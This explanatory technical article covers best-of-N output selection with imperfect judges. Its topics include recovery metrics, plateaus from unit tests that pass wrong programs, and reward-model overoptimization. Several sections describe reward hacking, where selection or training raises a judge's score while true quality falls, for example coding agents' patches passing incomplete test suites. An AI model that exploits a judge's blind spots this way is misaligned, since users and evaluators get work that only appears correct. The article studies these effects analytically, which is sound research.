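# How judge quality limits output selection, and whether generalist judges reduce reward hacking

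## How picking outputs with a judge works and what can limit it

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better results from a generative AI system without changing the system. The system produces N outputs for the same prompt, a scoring procedure scores each one, and the user receives the output with the highest score. Developers use the method for code, translations, mathematics problems and chatbot answers. Roboticists also use it, having a robot sample several possible movements, score each one in simulation and carry out the best.

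The N outputs form the candidate pool, and the judge is whatever scores them. It can be a test suite, a formula that compares texts, a reward model (a network trained on human preferences to output a number) or a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. The judge stands in for the target metric, which isn't available when the output is chosen. The target metric is the measure of quality that ultimately matters, such as whether a program is correct or how experts would rate an answer. In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of such methods to coverage, the chance that the pool holds at least one correct answer, and to the quality of the rule that turns the pool into a single answer.

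### A pool of four

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The judge scores below for these candidates are invented.

| Candidate | Judge score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.90 |
| B | 85 | 0.70 |
| C | 74 | 0.69 |
| D | 70 | 0.68 |

The judge picks B. Oracle selection, which chooses the candidate that is best on the target metric, picks A. The judge ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly, and its only mistake was ranking B above A. Even so, B is slightly worse than a random pick, which has an expected quality of about 0.74.

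Recovery puts a number on this. It is the share of oracle selection's gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (oracle's pick − random pick)

Each term is an average over many prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. For the single pool above, it is about −27%. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) splits the same quantity differently, writing the gain over random choice as the opportunity in the pool minus the loss in selection. In the example, the opportunity is about 0.16 and the loss is 0.20.

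*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software repositories with hidden tests as the target metric. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, attempted each task eight times. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. Selecting an attempt with a judge made of language-model critics and pairwise comparisons solved 76.4%, so recovery was 78.3%.

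Suppose a fifth candidate joins the invented pool, with a judge score of 95 and a true quality of 0.40. The winner's score rises from 85 to 95, but its true quality drops from 0.70 to 0.40. This is reward hacking, in which optimization raises the judge's score without raising the target metric. It does not require intent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which true quality must fall while the score keeps rising. The paper compares the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

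### Why the pool caps every judge

A judge, however good, can only select from the candidates that the generator produced. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) states this limit formally. If a correct candidate scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, the selected candidate cannot score higher than the best in the pool. Averaged over tasks, accuracy therefore cannot exceed that of oracle selection, which picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. This holds for any judge, whether or not the candidates are independent. A better judge can bring accuracy closer to this ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires new candidates. The paper's method feeds the judge's criticisms back to the generator, which then writes up to three more candidates. It beat selection from the fixed pool in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by small margins, and solved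 some programming problems for which every original candidate was wrong.

Drawing more samples from the same generator also raises the ceiling, but less than one might expect. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of samples grows, oracle accuracy approaches the share of tasks on which the generator has any chance of success. In their software experiment, going from eight attempts to 16 raised oracle accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2%. With eight attempts, 89% of the tasks their system failed had no correct patch to select, so a perfect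 judge would have added only 2.6 percentage points.

### Why choosing needs a signal from outside the generator

Drawing more samples does not reveal which ones are good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show this with a simple construction in which exactly one of M possible outputs is faulty, and the generator draws uniformly from all M regardless of which one it is. With M = 100, a draw is sound 99% of the time. Yet the draws look statistically the same whichever output is faulty, so even a million of them give no information about which one it is. Choosing reliably requires an external signal, such as the result of running the code, a proof checker, a type constraint, or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

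"Extrinsic" here means outside the generator's sampling process. The same model can still both write and assess the candidates, as in Tomihari and Ichikawa's experiments. This can work as long as examining a finished answer provides information that producing it did not.

In many real tasks, the pool itself provides one signal, which is how often each answer appears. Majority voting uses this signal and works well when correct answers agree and wrong ones vary. But its benefit is limited, and Iyengar reports that on MATH, a majority vote over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples stays near 43% while coverage climbs to 98%.

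A judge that picks the better of two candidates even slightly more than half the time can still select reliably if its repeated verdicts are independent, because the probability that the majority is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of verdicts. But the verdicts may not be independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a 500-problem subset of MATH were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, and more votes on such an answer only confirm the mistake. Extra judge calls lower the best precision a system can reach whenever they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar's judges met that condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

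Giving the judge better information helps more dependably than repetition, at least in the one controlled comparison that Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran. When they gave the judge access to the surrounding repository, recovery rose from 24% to 40% on a fixed pool of software patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

### The simplest model

If we assume that judge score and true quality are jointly normal within each prompt, we can calculate how much a judge of a given accuracy should recover. Landesberg gives the result, which takes only a few steps to derive.

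If true quality Q and judge score S are jointly normal, with correlation r, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages for the prompt, then S = rQ + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is standard normal noise independent of Q. The expected quality of a candidate with score S is rS. Best-of-N selection takes the candidate with the largest S. The expected value of that largest score is m(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so the expected quality of the pick is r × m(N). Oracle selection takes the candidate with the largest Q, which has expected quality m(N), while random choice has expected quality zero. Recovery, the judge's gain over random choice divided by the oracle's, is therefore r at every N.

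The value of m(N) is about 1.03 for N = 4 and about 1.77 for N = 16. With these values, the expected gains over random choice, in standard deviations of true quality, are as follows.

| Correlation r | N = 4 | N = 16 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 60% |
| 1.0 (oracle) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 100% |

A judge with r = 0.6 and 16 candidates does about as well as a perfect judge with four, so more sampling can make up for poor judgment up to a point. But m(N) grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 log N, so a judge with r = 0.3 would need around 2,000 candidates to match a perfect judge with four. The absolute loss also grows with N, even though recovery stays constant. At r = 0.6, the loss rises from 0.41 standard deviations at N = 4 to 0.71 at N = 16.

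The relevant correlation is the one among candidates for the same prompt. The correlation pooled across all prompts can be much higher, because a judge may recognise that easy prompts produce good answers overall, which does not help it choose between those answers. Landesberg proves that a given pooled correlation is compatible with any level of recovery. Recalibrating the scores cannot help either, because any strictly increasing transformation leaves the same candidate on top.

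The normal model overestimates recovery when candidates' scores tie. Language models asked for a mark out of 100 tend to reuse a few round values, and when several candidates share the top mark, the choice among them is random. In a simulation with judge noise held fixed, Landesberg finds that recovery falls from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 score levels and 40.8% with five. In real chatbot data with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, recovery was 21.0%, compared with the 27% the normal model predicts.

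Although the model is simple, it has experimental support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true human preference and trained much smaller reward models on its verdicts, using up to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured how far true reward rose as they optimized against the small models. A square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and they conclude that reward optimization closely resembles choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback. However, the stand-in was itself a neural network, and there is no reason to expect its errors to resemble those of a human panel. In their law, the gain depends on the smaller of two quantities, the amount of optimization and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge. If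 the judge was trained on little data, adding more candidates therefore soon stops helping.

### Proportional loss, plateau and downturn

In the mildest case, an imperfect judge recovers a constant fraction of the gain a perfect judge would provide, regardless of the number of candidates. More candidates always help, but less than they would with a perfect judge. This happens when the judge's errors behave like ordinary noise, with no extreme values and no connection to the candidate's quality.

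A plateau is a firmer limit, and it arises when some wrong outputs get the same top verdict as right ones, so further sampling produces more of both. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines such false positives in settings like code checked by unit tests. In Iyengar's analysis, success levels off at the share of correct candidates among those the judge accepts or, if the judge gives graded scores, among those with the very highest scores.

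In a downturn, true quality falls as N grows, because the highest scores belong disproportionately to poor candidates.

Which of these a judge produces depends on how it behaves at the top of its score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the generator's outputs by judge score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and write Q(u) for the average true quality at rank u. The expected quality under best-of-N is the average of Q(u) weighted by N·u^(N−1). As N rises, this weight concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, nearly half of selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. A judge can therefore be accurate over 99% of its range and still choose badly, and expected quality can fall as N rises only if Q(u) falls somewhere near the top.

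Gui and colleagues then examine how the judge's errors change the effect of adding candidates, assuming that true quality is bounded and that the judge's score is quality plus an independent error. With normal errors, more candidates never hurt. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, quality rises to a plateau below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, quality rises at first but eventually falls back to what random choice would give. The outcomes differ because enormous errors are so rare under a normal distribution that high quality remains the more likely explanation for an extreme score, whereas under a heavy-tailed distribution an enormous error is always more likely. Even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than random choice if the judge is most erratic about the poorest candidates, because the worst outputs then get the most extreme scores, including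 high ones.

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 candidates per prompt. In six of them, the outputs with the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved the same set of Python programming problems. On those problems, correctness with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Selecting with three other reward models lowered correctness from the second candidate onwards. The mathematics, science, general-knowledge and instruction-following tasks showed no such failure, though a pool of 32 is too small to reveal a defect confined to the top thousandth of scores.

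In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's policy fixed and deliberately introduced faults into the simulator that judged its candidate movements. Over all 60 task cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the gain achieved with a faultless simulator, which reached 49.8%. In one group of tasks, however, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Chance could account for much of that drop, because each figure comes from only 50 trials and the researchers singled out this group for showing the effect. Their count of individual decisions is firmer evidence. On one set of saved situations, under a rule that admitted only movements the judge predicted to be safe, the number of chosen movements that broke a safety constraint rose from 95 with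 five candidates to 161 with 75. Because the judge had predicted that these movements were safe, no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible shapes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Knowing that a judge is imperfect is not enough to tell which one will occur. For example, a judge that adds the same constant to every candidate's true score gets every score wrong but still selects the best candidate, because the ranking is unchanged.

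### Selecting from a pool and training against the judge

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model in this setting as a reranker, not as a training objective. Developers also use judges to change the generator. Reinforcement learning does this directly, by rewarding the generator for outputs that score well and adjusting its parameters accordingly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes an intermediate method, which ranks sampled outputs with a reward model and trains on the best of them.

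The difference matters because best-of-N selection can make an output at most N times as likely as it was before, since the output must first be among the N draws. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of containing some exploit of the judge, a pool of 16 has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of containing it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites the corresponding bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The bound is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. Training has no such fixed bound. It can make a behaviour common even if the original model almost never produced it, and the behaviour carries over to new prompts.

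In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), language models were trained with reinforcement learning to write code that draws pictures. By extrapolation, picking the best output from the untrained model would have needed about a million candidates per prompt to match the results of a thousand training steps. Earlier work put the equivalent figure for mathematics at only 100 to 1,000, so the number varies a great deal by task. Training can find better outputs that sampling would rarely produce, and it can find the judge's errors in the same way.

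Training against a judge isn't necessarily more dangerous than using it to select outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods using the same reward models and found a similar relation between the judge's score and true reward. Wahi adds that distance from the generator's ordinary outputs is not enough to rank methods by their exposure to a judge's errors. A judge with a blind spot close to those outputs will fail under light selection, while a generator can move far from them in a direction where the judge remains accurate. Still, a judge that holds up at N = 16 may not hold up as a training reward.

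### Three meanings of a better judge

People often call newer judges "better", which tends to conflate three properties that can vary separately: breadth, size and reasoning. Judges differ in breadth because a task-specific judge, such as a translation metric, is trained or written for one kind of task, while a generalist judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess outputs across many tasks and criteria. Size is usually counted in parameters. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

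General-purpose judges vary widely in how well they select outputs. Landesberg had five general-purpose language models judge the same 500 chatbot prompts, and their recovery ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%. Large judges can also do worse than random selection. In Gui and colleagues' programming problems, one of the reward models that did harm with as few as two candidates has 340 billion parameters. Choosing the best of 32 programs by its scores left correctness 7.6 percentage points lower than taking one program at random. Two models with 7 billion parameters lowered correctness by more than twice as much on the same problems, but the three models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

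A judge that reasons through a proof line by line may catch an error that a quick impression would miss. But reasoning also takes more computation, so a fair test would have to give a judge that doesn't reason the same budget, for instance by averaging several of its quick verdicts.

A judge trained on many tasks may be less likely to rely on a shortcut that works on one of them, but it may lack evidence that a specialised judge has, such as the result of running the code. Comparing a new generalist judge with an old task-specific one seldom shows whether breadth helps, because the new judge is typically larger and often reasons as well. To attribute a fall in reward hacking to breadth, one would want to compare a judge trained on a single task with one trained on many, using the same candidate pools. The two judges should be the same size, share a base model and give verdicts in the same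 form.

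## Code checked by incomplete unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of these tests is a judge that passes or fails each program, and the simplest way to use it is to sample programs until one passes. If the tests covered every requirement, this method could fail only by running out of attempts. But most suites leave some behaviour unchecked, and a program that is wrong only in that behaviour also passes.

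### Where the plateau comes from

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability p on each attempt. The tests pass a correct program with probability t, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false-positive rate. With probability pt, then, an attempt yields a correct program that passes, and with probability (1 − p)f it yields a wrong program that passes. Otherwise the program fails and the model tries again. A failure has no effect on the next attempt, so the program that finally passes is correct with probability

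pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

however many attempts came before it. With p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.1, this is 0.30 / 0.37, or about 0.81.

A model limited to N attempts may find no program that passes the tests. Iyengar proves that its chance of submitting a correct program is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that a single attempt passes (0.37 here).

| Attempts allowed | At least one correct in N draws | Submission correct | Submission wrong | Nothing passes |
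|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 19% | 0% |

Generating all N programs first and choosing at random among those that pass gives the same figures, because this is equivalent to shuffling the programs and taking the first one that passes.

The ceiling depends on how hard the problem is as well as on the tests. Passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 10 in the example, so odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7. On a harder problem with p = 0.05, the same tests give a ceiling of 34%. Cutting f to 0.01 would raise the two ceilings to 98% and 84%.

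### The HumanEval and MBPP experiment

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan describe this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers had built much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests served as the judge and the larger suites as the target metric, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. For example, one exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also converted the numbers to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

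The experiment used at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise. Models that were less accurate on single attempts had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and this relation was roughly linear across several model families. Some models therefore cannot catch up with stronger ones by resampling. For example, if GPT-4o's first attempts are correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs, extra attempts by the weaker model will never close the gap.

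Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. The larger suites have faults too. To avoid counting these as model errors, the researchers dropped 28 MBPP exercises on which every model's passing programs all failed the larger suite.

The paper often uses "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong programs that pass. The two can move in opposite directions. Iyengar computed f from the same released HumanEval samples and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so more of them pass the tests, but it makes so few that they are a small share of what passes. For example, about 5% of passing programs would be wrong for a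 model with p = 0.85 and f = 0.31, compared with 12% for one with p = 0.10 and f = 0.015. A developer who switches to a better generator therefore has to measure f again.

### Why late passes are worse

If returning no program counts as a failure, extra attempts never lower the chance of submitting a correct program, but they can lower a score that penalizes wrong submissions. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and zero if no program passed the tests, and subtracted points for a wrong program. With a four-point penalty on HumanEval, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the exercises.

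This pattern cannot arise on a single problem with fixed p, t and f. In the worked example, a pass is worth 0.81 − 0.19c on average, where c is the penalty, whichever attempt produces it. The model should therefore keep sampling indefinitely if c is below about 4.3 and never start if c is higher. The best number of attempts can be finite and above zero only when problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems pass within a few attempts and drop out, leaving mostly problems that the model rarely solves, where a pass is more likely to be false.

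The paper's appendix models this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of exercises as easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with p = 0.13. In this model, the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With a penalty of one point, these values give the following results.

| Attempt | Hard share of problems still open | First pass comes here and is correct | First pass comes here and is wrong | Average score if sampling stops here |
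|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.461 |
| 4 | over 99% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.452 |

The score peaks at two attempts because the third adds more wrong submissions than correct ones, though the share of problems with a correct submission keeps rising from 56% towards 72%.

The paper's finding that the best number of attempts is often below 10 therefore depends on the penalty for errors, which the paper does not estimate for any real use. The finding also depends on the model. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong passes grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers found no explanation for the difference between models.

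### Varying error rates, linked attempts and abstention

The simple formula uses a single f, but f differs between problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that f for the public tests was zero on most problems and high on a few. A benchmark's plateau is the average of the plateaus for its individual problems, which differs from the formula's result for the average f. If p is 0.3 throughout and f is zero on half the problems and 0.2 on the rest, the plateau is 84%, compared with 81% for a uniform f of 0.1. Results on problems with a tiny f also keep improving long after the others have levelled off, so a benchmark may show no plateau with an ordinary number of attempts. The loss from false passes over N attempts is at most N times the average f, so it is small when there are few attempts. For ten attempts and an average f of 0.1%, it is at most one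 percentage point.

It is safe to assume that attempts are independent when the model generates each program afresh from the same prompt. This holds even if most attempts misread the problem in the same way, because p and f for that problem already reflect the misreading. The assumption fails for coding agents that read the failed tests and revise their work. The formula does not cover their later attempts, which may be more correct or merely better fitted to the tests.

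Abstention matters because some systems submit a program even when none has passed. If t = 1, submitting one is pointless because every candidate must be wrong. If t is lower, a rejected candidate may be correct, so requiring a pass can reduce the number of tasks solved. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair tasks, the judge was a language model. When the system made one attempt and submitted the patch only if the judge scored it at least 0.5, the share of issues solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

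### Tests that fail correct programs

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) did much to raise hopes for resampling. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of issues from real repositories, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. But the same tests identified the successful patch and graded it, so any wrong patch that passed them counted as a solution.

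The researchers also looked for faults in their tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the suite gave inconsistent results when they ran it repeatedly on the same patch. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so patches that did not sort the output passed only when the order happened to match. The overall results were similar without the affected problems. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions the dataset lists as correct, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Some tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement had ruled out.

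Stroebl and colleagues consider such false negatives the lesser problem, since another attempt can replace a correct program that the tests reject. That is right if f is zero. Otherwise, a lower t reduces the ceiling as well as slowing the search. If the tests in the worked example rejected half of all correct programs, the ceiling would fall from 81% to 68%.

False negatives may also be the more common fault in new test suites. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) introduces a benchmark for reviving old software and reports 28 defects in the benchmark's own checks, including 24 false negatives and two false positives. In all but one case, the benchmark's creators had at first blamed the model. But the count may understate false positives, because undeserved passes seldom prompt an investigation the way unexpected failures do.

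When no tests exist, a correct answer among the samples can be hard to identify. On the MATH samples from *Large Language Monkeys*, coverage climbs to 98%, but majority voting, selection with a reward model, and the two combined all stall. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 improved each method by less than one percentage point. Brown and colleagues also read 105 correct solutions to easier, grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90%, so the correct answers were not mostly lucky guesses, and a better judge would have had sound reasoning to look for.

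### How much stronger tests change the numbers

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the repositories' remaining tests on patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each passing patch and the developers' fix, and found that 29.6% behaved differently. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. By extrapolation, about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

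Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a larger effect with a more aggressive method. A language model wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. It then produced deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

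The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 that had passed the original suite. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. If the stronger tests are taken as the truth, 37.8% of that agent's patches were wrong, and the original suite had passed 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, so f is about 0.44. Scores fell at least as much on harder tasks, by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

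Tests written with the official fix in mind may reject other valid fixes. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. Excluding those tasks reduces the rejected share to 15.2%, still well above the earlier estimate of 11%. Larger suites can also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's full test suite but failed on an input that a model had searched for to expose its error.

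### Choosing among the programs that pass

The plateau applies to a selector that treats all passing programs alike. A selector can exceed it by using a second source of evidence to rank those programs. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, sampled 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task from a model that solved 34.4% with a single attempt. At least one patch was correct on 64.4% of tasks. They trained one model to write tests and another to read an agent's work and estimate whether its patch was correct. Selection by either method alone levelled off at 42% to 43%, but the two combined reached 51%. If the single-attempt rate stands in for random choice, recovery rose from a little over a quarter to 55%. The two methods have different weaknesses. Generated tests often leave several patches tied, while the model that estimates correctness can give weight to the agent's account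 of its work instead of the patch itself.

Later verifiers do better. The verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts the test report without running the tests. Using its scores to choose among eight patches raised the share of problems solved from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two older verifiers, including the one from *R2E-Gym*, reached about 59.5% on the same task. However, these gains are measured against SWE-bench Verified's original tests, and a verifier that learns to predict those tests may learn their omissions as well as what makes a patch correct.

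Even incomplete tests can make resampling worthwhile. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model eight attempts. From the programs that passed the visible tests, they chose one using the probability the model had assigned to each, then scored it on held-out tests. The small model nearly matched a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on MBPP+ (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on three other benchmarks by 0.4 to 6.1 points. This is consistent with the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe, which prevents a weaker model from catching up only when the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above the highest accuracy the weaker model can reach by resampling.

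The results were worse when the model wrote its own tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, a compressed version of the small model with 50 attempts reached 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests and 53.5% with its own. To find the source of the loss, Galanti and colleagues enlarged the pool to 500 programs and grouped those that passed and failed the same generated tests. No selector using only those test results can distinguish programs within a group. Even a perfect choice among the groups fell 5.4 to 18.6 points short of oracle selection, depending on the benchmark, and the actual selection rule lost another 4.3 to 7.7 points. On BigCodeBench, the main problem was that correct and incorrect programs often had identical test results. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 57% of tasks had no correct program among the 500, so better tests could not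 have helped on those tasks.

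## Learned reward models and the cost of sampling too much

Programmers can test code, but no comparable check exists for essays or advice. To select among such outputs, developers usually train a judge on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then give a language model a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the model to predict the annotators' choices.

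Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's score. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The weakness of this training is that the annotators compared ordinary outputs. The top scorer among thousands of candidates is rarely ordinary, and the training data may hold little evidence about outputs like it.

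### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring the damage with human judges would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 answer pairs that the gold model had labelled. They then used a small model to pick the best of N answers and scored that answer with the gold model. As N grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

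They found that the gold score's gain over random choice follows

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each judge and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N. If u is again an output's rank by judge score, ordinary outputs are spread evenly over u, while selected outputs have density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over selected outputs, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so

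KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is exact if no two outputs tie and an upper bound if some do.

The following gains use invented constants, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| N | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

True reward peaks at d = α/2β, which here is about 150 candidates. Because d grows so slowly with N, sampling several times that many loses little true reward and mostly wastes computation. But by 60,000 candidates, the gain has fallen to roughly what four would give. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000, the largest N in the table.

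Larger judges did better. Both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's size, and β fell as size increased, which the researchers interpreted as growing robustness. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons improved judges considerably, while making four passes over the original set did not help. There was also weak evidence that judges with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whether they reached that error through size or data.

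Replacing a generator of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion reduced the gain from selection, because the larger model's outputs were better to begin with. The gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence, so the stronger generator did not exploit the judge sooner.

These experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3-family models. The gold model was itself a learned reward model, so its mistakes may resemble those of the judges trained on its labels. The experiments also don't account for differences between the gold model's scores and human judgments, so in practice the downturn may come earlier.

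Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues later derived one, in which the attainable gain grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their argument treats the quality of every possible output as an independent normal draw. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of those outputs are possible answers to a new prompt, a judge can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws, whose expected quality is at most √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations above average. Doubling the attainable gain therefore requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Their bounds also imply that the useful number of candidates lies between p√M and pM, up to a constant factor.

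Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, which the theory represents only through p. The law still fits the experiments closely, but so does growth proportional to log M. For the smallest judge, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and logarithmic growth explained 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Returns clearly diminish as M grows, even if the exact form is unsettled. The pattern held when noisy labelling reversed a third of the preferences.

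### Errors that shrink the gain and errors that reverse it

Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. Independent normal noise in the judge's score reduces the true gain by a fixed proportion, as in the joint-normal model. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, half of any apparent gain is real. In the fitted curve, this kind of error makes α smaller than the slope of the judge's own score.

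The β term arises only if the judge's error grows as selection gets stronger. In the researchers' example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the judge may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. That alone would only stop true reward from rising. For it to fall, the very long answers must be worse than the moderately long ones they displace.

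A correlation with no causal link behaves more like noise. For example, informative answers may be both long and good, so a judge that rewards length helps until it starts to pick answers that are long for other reasons.

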